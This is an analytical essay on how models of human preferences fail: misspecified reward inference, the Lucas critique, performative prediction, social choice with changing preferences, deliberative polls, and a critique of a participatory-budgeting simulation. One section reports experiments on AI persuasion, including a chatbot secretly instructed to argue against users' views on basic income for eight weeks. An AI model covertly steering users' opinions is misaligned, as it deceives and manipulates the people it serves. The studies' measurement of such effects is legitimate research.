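Modellers can make progress if they know something besides behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and could then infer what the players believed about their chances with each serve. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes watching people perform tasks with known goals, learning how their behaviour relates to those goals, and using this to interpret other behaviour. That works if people make decisions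 the same way in both settings. For a vote on playgrounds, it is hard to think of a practice task in which the council already knows what each resident wants. Asking residents directly helps, but the modeller then assumes that their answers reflect their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of questions altered how people assessed their own values.

A wrong assumption about how people decide can do more damage than their bad decisions. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that whether the program assumed the right bias mattered much more than which bias the person had. One simulated person took a nearby reward because they couldn't see far enough to notice a more distant one. A program that assumed noisy rationality would infer that the distant reward was not worth much more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives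 the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they have no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. At worst, a mistake about which options people had leads the program to infer the opposite of what they want.

Modellers will always make some mistakes of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, so modellers need to know how much a small error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. They construct cases where the model of behaviour is almost exactly right and yet the squared error in the inferred preferences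 is more than half the largest possible. These cases are contrived, because the person's oddities fall on exactly the actions that the program happened to observe. Under a further condition, they prove that on average

squared error in inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour,

where c measures how sharply people's choices distinguish one set of preferences from another. The condition is roughly that making chocolate more appealing never pushes a chocolate lover towards vanilla. If it holds, a better behavioural assumption guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails, so a modeller who relies on the limit should explain why the condition holds in their case.

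### Policies that change behaviour

A tool can describe past behaviour correctly and still mislead, because the policy it recommends changes that behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the leading economic models of the time had this flaw. Their general form was

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ).

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ includes things the government controls, such as tax rates, and eₜ is a random shock. The symbol θ stands for numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists changed x and held F and θ fixed. But F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can change those expectations, and therefore F and θ.

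One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which cuts the tax bill of firms that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits on the implicit assumption that firms regard every tax change as permanent. Yet governments use these credits to bring investment forward in a slump, which works best if firms expect the credit to end and hurry to buy. In a simple model, Lucas found that switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want in proportion to

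1 + r + (q − s)(1 − δ),

where r is the annual cost of capital and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If there is no credit this year, q is the probability of one next year. If there is a credit this year, s is the probability that it continues. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For a credit that nobody expected but that everybody believes will last (q = 0, s = 1), the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years (q = 0.2, s = 0), it equals 1.31, which is about 4.5 times as much. In the most extreme case (q = 1, s = 0), the ratio is about seven.

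These ratios come from a model in which firms adjust within a single year, and Lucas thought a more realistic delay would probably make them somewhat smaller. Even so, a finance minister planning a temporary credit would have wanted the original study to include the sentence "We assume that firms expect the credit to be permanent."

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasts can be accurate as long as policy stays much the same, so their accuracy is not evidence that a model can compare different policies. Lucas's own approach also makes a behavioural assumption, that people know the government's rule and form sensible expectations about it. Lucas saw little hope of predicting how people would respond to a new policy or to a government trying to fool them.

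Economists have tried to solve the problem by estimating people's preferences, which they hope will stay the same when policy changes. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data could not show what a much lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred Danish drivers' preferences and then simulated other tax rates.

This leads back to the difficulty of inferring preferences, even if people are perfectly rational. Consider a student who goes to an evening course every week. She may enjoy it, or she may dislike it and expect a better job at the end. Her attendance is the same either way, but if employers stopped recognising the certificate, she would quit only in the second case. Rawat and Rust give the general form. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, let s′ be the situation that follows, and let β be the weight a person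 puts on the future. For any function h, behaviour stays the same if we replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h(s′)) − h(s).

The substitution moves value between the present and the future, as in the two explanations of the student's attendance. Once actions have different consequences, the two reward functions can lead to different behaviour. But some predictions are the same under either function, so modellers should check whether their recommendation depends on which one they choose.

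### Forecasts that change behaviour

Forecasts can also change what people do, as when a bank refuses to lend to a customer it expects to default, and the refusal keeps the customer's credit record poor. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of such forecasts.

In their notation, θ stands for the numbers that define a forecasting model, and D(θ) is how the population behaves once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. The model's "performative risk" is its average loss on the behaviour it brings about:

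PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would predict that behaviour better:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to the district that gets few projects because few of its residents vote. Suppose that without forecasts, 70% of residents in one district and 30% in another would vote. The council now funds more projects where it predicts high turnout. As a result, each point that a forecast is above 50% raises turnout by 0.2 points from that starting level, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% and 30%, and turnout is 74% and 26%. The council retrains the model, which predicts 74% and 26%, and turnout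 is 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 75% and 25% and match turnout exactly. A council that checked only accuracy would not notice that the gap between the districts had grown from 40 points to 50.

Retraining settles down if people don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ, which means that it curves upwards steeply enough to give one clear best model.
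- The loss is smooth with constant β, which means that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data.
- The population is ε-sensitive, which means that moving θ by a distance d shifts people's behaviour by at most εd.

A model's predictions can change the data it is later retrained on. If the loss function is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and ε bounds how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, then repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model when ε < γ/β. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose an app forecasts how full a beach will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Everyone goes if the forecast is below one-half, and nobody goes otherwise. A forecast of 0 fills the beach, so the retrained app predicts 1. That forecast empties the beach, so the app next predicts 0, and the forecasts keep alternating.

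*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends these results to tools that update after every observation. It proves that such a tool converges to stability if its average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A beach app of this kind could keep its forecast near one-half while the beach filled on some days and emptied on others.

A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error. In the turnout example, the average squared error for individual residents is lowest if the council predicts 83% and 17%, which leads to turnout of 77% and 23%. These exaggerated forecasts have a lower error because they make residents of each district behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models and lowest-error models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive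 to changes in the data, and people react only weakly to the predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining leads to the model with the largest performative risk. Neither stability nor low error shows whether residents are better off, so a council that retrains its software should also say how it expects the forecasts to affect turnout.

A modeller needs to know ε to use the theorem, and usually nobody does. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but had to assume how borrowers would respond.

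### Fixed and changing rankings

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. In the form that Flanigan and Volić give, W(A) is the set of all possible rankings of the options A, with ties allowed, and n is the number of voters. A voting method is a function

F: W(A)ⁿ → W(A),

which takes one ranking from each voter and returns one for the group. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such function can meet all of these conditions:

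- No single voter always gets their way.
- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two.

In Arrow's framework, the voting method F must work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. But the framework assumes that each voter has exactly one complete ranking, which exists before the counting starts and which neither the method nor the campaign can change. The theorem still holds when people change their minds, because it applies to whatever rankings they hold when they vote.

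Treating rankings as fixed causes more trouble when researchers compare voting methods. Flanigan and Volić give an example in which the same eleven voters' rankings of four candidates elect A under the Condorcet method, B under the Borda count (which awards points for each place in a ranking), and C under instant runoff. Lucas's argument applies when researchers make such comparisons with ballots from real elections, because people might have behaved differently under another method, a problem already seen in Aarau.

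Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, let voters' rankings change. They use a Markov decision process, which models a series of decisions that each affect the chances of what comes next. Each state is the full set of voters' current rankings, and a social choice function picks an option in each state. If a council funds a cycle path this year, for example, some residents may take up cycling and want another, while others may decide that cyclists have received enough. Parkes and Procaccia aim to find the function that does best over time while meeting conditions of the kind Arrow studied.

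With three projects and ten voters, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible states, one for each combination of rankings. Parkes and Procaccia use symmetries to make such problems manageable. For example, if it doesn't matter which voter holds which ranking, only 3,003 combinations remain.

*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023) distinguishes static preferences from dynamic ones, and classifies those studied by Parkes and Procaccia as "adaptive". A modeller who drops the assumption of fixed preferences has to assume something about how they change. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) assumes that the planner knows the probability of each change, and that these probabilities depend only on the current state and decision. A resident's fifth disappointment in a row would then have the same effect as the first, unless the modeller included past disappointments in the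 state. Few councils know such probabilities for their residents, so a model of changing preferences may well involve more assumptions that need disclosing than a model of fixed ones. A planner who maximises satisfaction over many years might also do best by choosing projects that teach residents to want whatever is cheap, and whether that is acceptable is an ethical question that can't be settled mathematically.

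Researchers are still working on the problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to infer preferences from imperfect behaviour assumed that the way people act stays fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose using social choice theory to give the public a say in how companies build AI systems. Their framework aggregates preferences, but they expect many people will need to deliberate before they have any. Flanigan and Volić regard combining models of opinion change with voting rules as a major unsolved challenge.

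### An election forecast that can defeat itself

Suppose that last year, out of every 100 voters, 40 chose A, 35 chose C and 25 chose B. The candidate with the most votes wins, and B's supporters all prefer C to A. A forecasting tool that assumes votes are fixed predicts that A will win again. If a share f of B's supporters read the forecast and switch to C, then C has 35 + 25f votes and wins if f is greater than 0.2.

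| Share of B's supporters who move (f) | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 35 | A wins |
| 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 40 | 15 | 45 | C wins |

Some of B's supporters voted differently, although nobody's preferences had changed and B's supporters had ranked the candidates B, C, A all along. A note that the tool "assumes fixed preferences" would not have revealed the problem, because that assumption was correct. A more useful note would read: "This forecast assumes that everyone votes as they did last year. If more than a fifth of B's supporters move to C, C will win." From this, B's supporters would learn that they could decide the result, and A's campaign would learn that its lead was not safe.

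Another advantage of the note is that its sentence about a fifth of B's supporters is true whatever they do, whereas publishing a prediction of the winner can make it false. Suppose that 40% of B's supporters move whenever the tool predicts a win for A, and none do when it predicts a win for C. Publishing "A will win" then makes C win, and publishing "C will win" makes A win, so neither prediction can come true once people have read it.

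A forecast of the margin might do better if B's supporters respond gradually. Suppose f is 0.08 times A's predicted lead in points, and zero if A is not predicted to lead. If the tool predicts a lead of L points for A, the actual lead is 5 − 2L. A predicted lead of about 1.7 points would then be correct, but retraining wouldn't find it. A forecast of a 5-point lead produces a 5-point defeat for A, a forecast of that defeat brings the 5-point lead back, and the cycle repeats. These voters react with a strength of 2, which is above γ/β, since that ratio is 1 for squared error.

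Only evidence about real people, not theory, can show whether f is nearer 0.02 or 0.4. Its value depends on how many of B's supporters see the forecast, believe it, and care enough about stopping A to give up on B. If only 30% of them see it, two-thirds of those would have to switch for f to reach the threshold. Councils and ministers likewise need evidence to know how strongly turnout responds to funding or how quickly firms will react to a tax credit. A modeller who does not know f can still publish the threshold, and a reader who knows the local voters may have a fair idea whether f will reach it.

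## Whether voters' preferences stay fixed: surveys and experiments

Researchers have to question real people more than once to find out whether they keep the same rankings, as B's supporters did in that example. Some researchers only repeat the questionnaire, while others add an activity between rounds, such as a weekend of discussion or a conversation with a chatbot.

All of these studies record answers, which can change even when preferences don't. Someone who is tired on Monday may answer differently on Tuesday without having changed her mind. But a tool that works from her answers can make mistakes whether her preference changed or only her answer did.

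### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred, sometimes with the patients' left and right positions swapped to make the questions harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated questions and 86 to 88% of the time on the three that divided people.

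These figures are less impressive than they look, because someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 59% over 20 answers. One side usually comes out slightly ahead by chance. A score of 86% is therefore about two-thirds of the way from tossing a coin to perfect consistency. People were less consistent on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

How much this matters depends on what the tool is for. Suppose 60% of residents usually favour the playground and 40% the library, and on any given day 14% of each group give the other answer. The playground then gets 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or 57% of the vote, and still wins. In a large group, random changes shrink a lead but rarely reverse it. They do more harm in software that learns one person's preferences from a single session and then advises that person. Some software also chooses each question based on earlier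 answers so that it can ask fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises modellers who use this method to check their assumptions about people's preferences and how much the answers are likely to vary.

The control group in an American experiment provides better evidence about political views, and over a longer period, than two weeks of questions about imaginary patients. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed this group of 844 registered voters in 2019 and again ten months later. They combined each person's answers on 26 issues that sharply divided the parties into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Average scores hardly changed, even though a pandemic had begun in the meantime.

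This is good evidence that overall public opinion is stable on well-known partisan issues. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because someone who moves left on immigration and right on taxes can end up with the same score as before. It also does not apply very well to a vote on cycle paths, where most people have no party line to follow.

According to Fishkin and colleagues, political scientists generally accept that people's votes are rooted in group loyalties and are much harder to change than their views on issues. If that is right, a modeller can more safely assume that votes stay fixed in a general election than in a referendum on an unfamiliar policy. However, the other half of their experiment, in which people discussed the issues, makes this less certain.

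### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think before and after they discuss an issue at length. The organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts. Participants then fill in the original questionnaire again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine of these polls, covering 13 issues from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy.

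In eight of the 13 cases, a different option beat every other head to head after the weekend. Software that treated the first answers as final would have recommended an option that the participants, as a group, no longer preferred. This doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because a few changed answers can change the result of a close contest.

List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people's rankings became more orderly. Suppose the council could build a small, medium or large playground. If everyone thinks about the choice in terms of size, a resident whose favourite is the small one will prefer the medium to the large. Rankings that fit a common order in this way are called single-peaked, because each person's support falls on either side of a favourite. When everyone's rankings fit the same order, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, such as small over medium,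 medium over large, and large over small. Arrow's framework also has to allow for rankings that fit no common order.

The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single order. This share rose by an average of 10 percentage points over the weekend. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy, but did not rise on the three best-known issues. Among the participants who finished with the most knowledge it rose by 15 points, compared with 5 among those who finished with the least. However, participants did not generally converge on the same favourite, and by List and colleagues' measure, agreement about the best option increased in only four cases.

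Results from New Haven suggested that most of the change came from the discussions at the event rather than from the briefing papers. Half the participants there discussed the local airport first, and the other half started with sharing tax revenue between towns. But these polls measured opinion at the end of the weekend, so they don't show how long the new rankings lasted.

The America in One Room experiment brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five national issues. The control group's views barely changed, but among participants the average Republican and the average Democrat moved closer together on 20 of the 26 divisive proposals, in some cases because one party's supporters shifted by about 40 percentage points. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found large falls in hostility between the two parties' supporters. Ten months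 later, participants' policy views had mostly returned to where they started, and the remaining difference from the control group was too small to count as a lasting effect. Assuming that preferences on these issues were fixed would therefore have been wrong over the weekend but fairly accurate over ten months.

Voting intentions followed a different pattern. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among participants. In the 2024 article, Fishkin and colleagues argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely, and ten months later they were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Much of the difference in voting came from people whose policy views had been slightly left of centre from the start. One reading is that these people's policy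 preferences changed very little, but their votes came to match those preferences better.

A gap that large deserves some suspicion. Fishkin and colleagues checked that the two groups were similar in demographics and party, and that the people who dropped out of either group weren't an unusual mix. Still, people who agree to spend a long weekend on politics may differ from others in ways a questionnaire misses, and the result comes from one group before one unusual election.

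### Conversations with chatbots

Few people spend a weekend at a hotel discussing policy before they vote, but they can easily talk to a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some talked to an AI system that tried to persuade them and others to a human who did the same, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control group, AI moved opinion by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8, and professional canvassers by 7.

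An average shift of 14 points doesn't mean that anyone's ranking changed, since a person can become less enthusiastic about a policy and still support it. More relevant to voting, 48% of those who began opposed to the policy ended up in favour after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some would presumably have switched without hearing any argument, because people answer difficult questions inconsistently, but that can't explain the difference between AI and humans.

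AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so someone who changes their mind after such a conversation has not necessarily become better informed.

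Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later and found that most of the effect had faded. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

These participants were paid, and the researchers had assigned them a topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.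 The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, which moved it by 0.034. On a ballot measure to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1, too little to distinguish from zero.

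Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covert chatbot, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068. Mentioning an argument in passing is also much less persuasive than discussing it at length.

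The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect straight afterwards, while people may have met the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the one in the British study, it would be down to about 0.05 after ten months, though the covert effect would presumably fade too. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented a favourable view of it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, well within the length of an election campaign.

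Basic income is also an issue on which many Americans have no firm view, and Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects in a high-profile election. Their result is mildly reassuring for a modeller, because the conditions that make people's opinions easy to move are uncommon in ordinary life.

### Questions that shape the answer

The form of a question can change the preferences people express, even if nobody tries to persuade them. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. One group of 60 people had to choose one patient from each pair. The other group, of 62 people, could also ask for a coin flip, and did so in 30% of their answers.

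Modellers often assume that people are undecided only when the options are about equally good. In that case, it shouldn't matter whether they ignore the coin flips or count each one as half a vote for each patient. The proportions should match those from the group that had to choose. They didn't:

| How the votes were collected and counted | Votes for the less popular patient in each pair |
|---|---|
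| Everyone had to choose | 17% |
| Coin flips allowed, then ignored | 11% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split equally | 23% |

The same patient was ahead on all 15 questions in both groups, so a hospital could have identified the preferred patient from forced choices alone, but it would have learned much less about how strongly people felt. On one question, the group that had to choose split 54 to 6, but when people could ask for a coin flip, 35 out of 62 did. McElfresh and colleagues also describe a choice between two patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most of those who could ask for a coin flip did so. Software trained on the forced choices would treat a difference of one drink a week as enough to decide who gets a kidney.

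The two groups contained different people, so the experiment can't show how any one person's answers would have changed. The statistical test also treated each person's 15 answers as if they came from separate people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A second, larger experiment tested several explanations for why people were undecided, and none fitted everyone. The usual assumption, that the two patients seemed about equally deserving, was the best fit for 27% of those who asked for a coin flip at least once. For another 21%, the best fit was that both patients seemed deserving, even if one was more so.

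Ballots have the same problem. Under Aarau's three-project minimum, someone who cared about only one project would have appeared to support two others.

Surveys like these don't show what people are thinking when they hesitate. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how a hospital should allocate kidneys. While explaining their answers, four changed their minds about whether some fact about a patient should count. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the operation shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change those judgements.

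Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual methods for learning moral preferences rest on a doubtful assumption, that people already have stable preferences which a formula with fixed weights can describe. The interviews can't show how often the assumption fails, because they included only twenty people and two of the three choices came from the earlier kidney study, where people's answers to them had been unstable. Asking people for their reasons may also have caused some of the changes in their answers. But the interviews make it plausible that some people work out what they think as they answer, in which case their first answers are a poor guide to what they would want on reflection. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys, which seems sensible for any tool that will make many decisions from a few answers.

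### When fixed preferences are a fair approximation

The length of time between a survey and a decision is a poor guide to whether preferences will stay fixed, because opinions may change less in ten quiet months than in one weekend of discussion. What people will hear in between, and how soon they will vote after hearing it, are more useful guides. A temporary change in opinion still matters if the vote takes place before opinions drift back. For example, if residents approve a cycle path the day after a persuasive campaign, the path will still be there when they return to their old views.

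Treating preferences as fixed is a fair approximation for software that only counts ballots already cast, because the software doesn't need to predict whether people will change their minds. It is also reasonable for estimating the public's average position on long-debated partisan issues over several months. The voting gap after America in One Room is a reason not to extend the assumption to votes when something unusual has engaged people in the campaign. The assumption is safer for lopsided results than for close ones, and for estimates about large groups than for estimates about individuals.

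Treating voters' preferences as fixed is a poor approximation for unfamiliar local questions when a campaign, public meeting or citizens' assembly comes between the survey and the vote. This is often the case in participatory budgeting, where residents may first hear of a project when they see it on the list. The approximation is also poor for a tool that learns someone's moral views from a single session, and for a chatbot that discusses the options with voters, because the chatbot may change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

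Modellers most need to state the assumption in these cases, with enough detail for a councillor to judge it. If the software relies on an October survey and residents vote in March, the councillor needs to know when the survey was done, whether people could answer "no preference", what residents have heard about the projects since, and how small a shift in opinion would change the list.

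## Simulated elections and the voters built into them

A council that wants to know how residents would respond to a new ballot or counting rule can ask them or simulate them. In an agent-based model, many simulated decision-makers follow stated rules, and their choices together produce the overall result. The modeller has to decide what these voters want, what they know and how they learn, and those decisions can largely determine the result.

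### A simulation of Aarau and Toulouse

Adams and colleagues, who made openness about assumptions their first ethical requirement, simulated two real votes. In Aarau in 2023, 1,703 people voted on 33 projects with a budget of 50,000 francs. In Toulouse in 2019, 1,494 people voted on 30 projects with a budget of €1 million. Each simulated voter, or agent, stands for one real voter and has ten points to give to projects in Aarau or seven in Toulouse.

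Adams and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that modellers should be clear about "what assumptions were made and why", because a model can capture a system from only one perspective, which the modeller chooses by deciding what to include and what to assume. They apply this especially to assumptions about how voters decide, which they think related work often takes for granted. They also share Birhane's worry about tying people to their past, so they offer general insights instead of telling each resident how to vote.

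They object that most earlier simulations give every voter a complete ranking of the options at the start, which leaves out how voters form their preferences. Someone facing 33 projects, from a public herb garden to a children's disco, has to work out an opinion of each one. When a voter compromises, a ranking also shows the modeller only how far down the list the voter had to go, not what the voter gave up, such as a large project or a favourite cause.

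The agents in their model have favourite causes instead, drawn from nine "impact areas" such as culture, welfare and environmental protection, and they judge each project by the areas it serves. For voter v and the set of winning projects W, the reward function that the agents learn to maximise is

R(v, W) = Σ log C(w) × |p(v) ∩ i(w)| / |p(v)| × |p(v) ∩ i(w)| / |i(w)| × a(w) / T,

with one term in the sum for each winning project w. The four factors are:

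- log C(w), the logarithm of the project's cost, so that value rises with cost but much more slowly
- |p(v) ∩ i(w)| / |p(v)|, the fraction of the voter's favoured areas that the project serves
- |p(v) ∩ i(w)| / |i(w)|, the fraction of the project's areas that the voter favours
- a(w) / T, the fraction of the voter's points that went to the project.

Suppose a voter favours culture, sport and education, and gives four of her ten points to a 5,000-franc street festival that serves culture and public space. She gets 8.5 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 4/10, or about 0.57, if the festival wins, and nothing from it if it loses.

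Each agent has its own neural network, which estimates how much reward a choice will bring. The agents vote, the program counts the ballots and hands out rewards, and the agents adjust their estimates. This cycle repeats for 400 training rounds. There are about 1.5 billion ways to divide ten points among 33 projects, so the network picks a project for each point separately, which leaves 330 options to evaluate. This shortcut made it possible to simulate every voter. The largest of the earlier studies that Adams and colleagues compare had 100 agents.

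The table compares the real ballots with those of the trained agents, under both counting rules in both cities. Satisfaction is the percentage of winning projects that a voter voted for. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 (everyone equal) to 1. Each voter's share of spending comes from dividing the cost of every winning project equally among the people who voted for it.

| Real ballots → trained agents | Aarau, equal shares | Aarau, greedy | Toulouse, equal shares | Toulouse, greedy |
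|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | 16.9% → 31.1% | 27.8% → 36.7% | 9.85% → 23.6% | 14.6% → 25.0% |
| Lowest satisfaction of any voter | 0% → 5.26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 8.70% | 0% → 5.26% |
| Inequality of satisfaction (Gini) | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.34 → 0.12 |
| Average share of spending | 28.8 → 31.2 francs | 29.1 → 24.5 francs | €667 → €502 | €669 → €567 |

The agents gave at least as many of their points to projects in the cheaper half of the list as the real voters did, and fewer to projects in the more expensive half. Adams and colleagues conclude that voters could reach a fairer and more satisfying result by compromising on cost, and that policymakers should make sure the ballot includes cheap projects.

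### Checking the results

The average share of spending, which is the money spent on projects that somebody voted for divided by the number of voters, fell in three of the four cases. Toulouse's budget was €669 per voter, so an average share of €502 means that a quarter of the money went unspent or paid for projects with no votes. Under the greedy rule, the same was true of about 15% of the budget in Toulouse and 17% in Aarau. Residents might not think a result is fairer if this happens to a quarter of their budget.

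The one increase looks like a mistake. Aarau's entire budget is 29.4 francs per voter, so the average share cannot be 31.2 under the published definition.

The rise in satisfaction is real but less impressive than it looks, because the measure depends on how many projects a voter supports. If a voter scattered ten points at random over Aarau's 33 projects, each project would have a 1 − (32/33)¹⁰ chance of receiving at least one point, so the voter would on average have supported 26.5% of the winners, whichever projects won. Real voters supported 16.9% of the winners under equal shares. Random voting would therefore produce about two-thirds of the improvement that the trained agents achieved. In Toulouse, a random voter would on average have supported 21% of the winners, which accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement under equal shares.

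Training raised the agents' satisfaction above that of untrained agents, whose choices are essentially random. Under the greedy rule in Aarau, real voters were already slightly more satisfied than random voting would make them. But this measure compares the winners with a voter's ballot, not with what the voter wanted, so switching to a likely winner automatically raises a voter's satisfaction score.

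### What the agents want and know

Adams and colleagues assume that voters are purely self-interested, and they explain why. Other simulations reward agents for the general good or for agreeing with their neighbours. Adams and colleagues accept that evidence could justify both rewards, but leave them out so that nobody can object that the compromise isn't in voters' own interest. This is a good reason, since more generous voters would presumably compromise at least as readily. "Self-interested" is slightly misleading, though, because a wealthy agent that favours welfare would count as self-interested too.

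A stranger assumption is that agents gain nothing from a winning project unless they voted for it. Under this rule, a parent who wants a playground but gives all her points to other projects gets no reward when the playground wins. In real life she can take her children there however she voted. The formula therefore rewards agents for backing winners, and an agent will abandon a project it likes for one that was going to win anyway. A resident who followed this strategy would often gain nothing except the pleasure of being on the winning side. The article states the rule openly but does not justify it or discuss it as an assumption about voters. This seems a more serious problem for the article's advice to voters than any limitation it lists.

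The agents' favoured areas come from the real ballots. Adams and colleagues assume that voters favour every impact area of every project they voted for. They call this "a crude assumption", because someone may support a project despite one of its areas. The assumption also ignores how many points each project received. If a resident gave eight points to a sports project and one each to two others to meet Aarau's three-project minimum, the corresponding agent favours all the areas of those projects equally. An agent based on a resident whose votes covered all nine areas values a project labelled with three areas three times as much as an equally expensive project labelled with one. Members of the research group labelled projects themselves where the data had no labels, so their judgements affect how such an agent values projects.

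Some of this was testable. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey before the Aarau vote asked people which of nine areas they supported, from education to health, and whether they would prefer the money to benefit everyone or themselves. For voters who took the survey, the modellers could have compared these answers with the areas inferred from their ballots.

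The simulation also drops the three-project minimum, to make the agents' choices simpler to compute. Pournaras explains that Aarau introduced the minimum to prevent severe strategic voting, in which people put every point on one project. The reward function encourages this behaviour, because reward rises in proportion to points and one agent among 1,703 can rarely change who wins. An agent therefore does best by putting all ten points on the project with the highest expected reward. The agents evidently didn't learn to do this, because they voted for nearly a third of the winners, which would have been impossible with all their points on one project. Four hundred rounds may have been too few for them to learn the strategy.

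Four hundred rounds is still far more practice than any resident gets. The agents repeat one election with the same projects until they can predict fairly well how the others will vote, while Aarau's residents voted once. Software could make up for some of that missing practice by advising residents, but if they all received the same advice, their new votes would change each project's chances.

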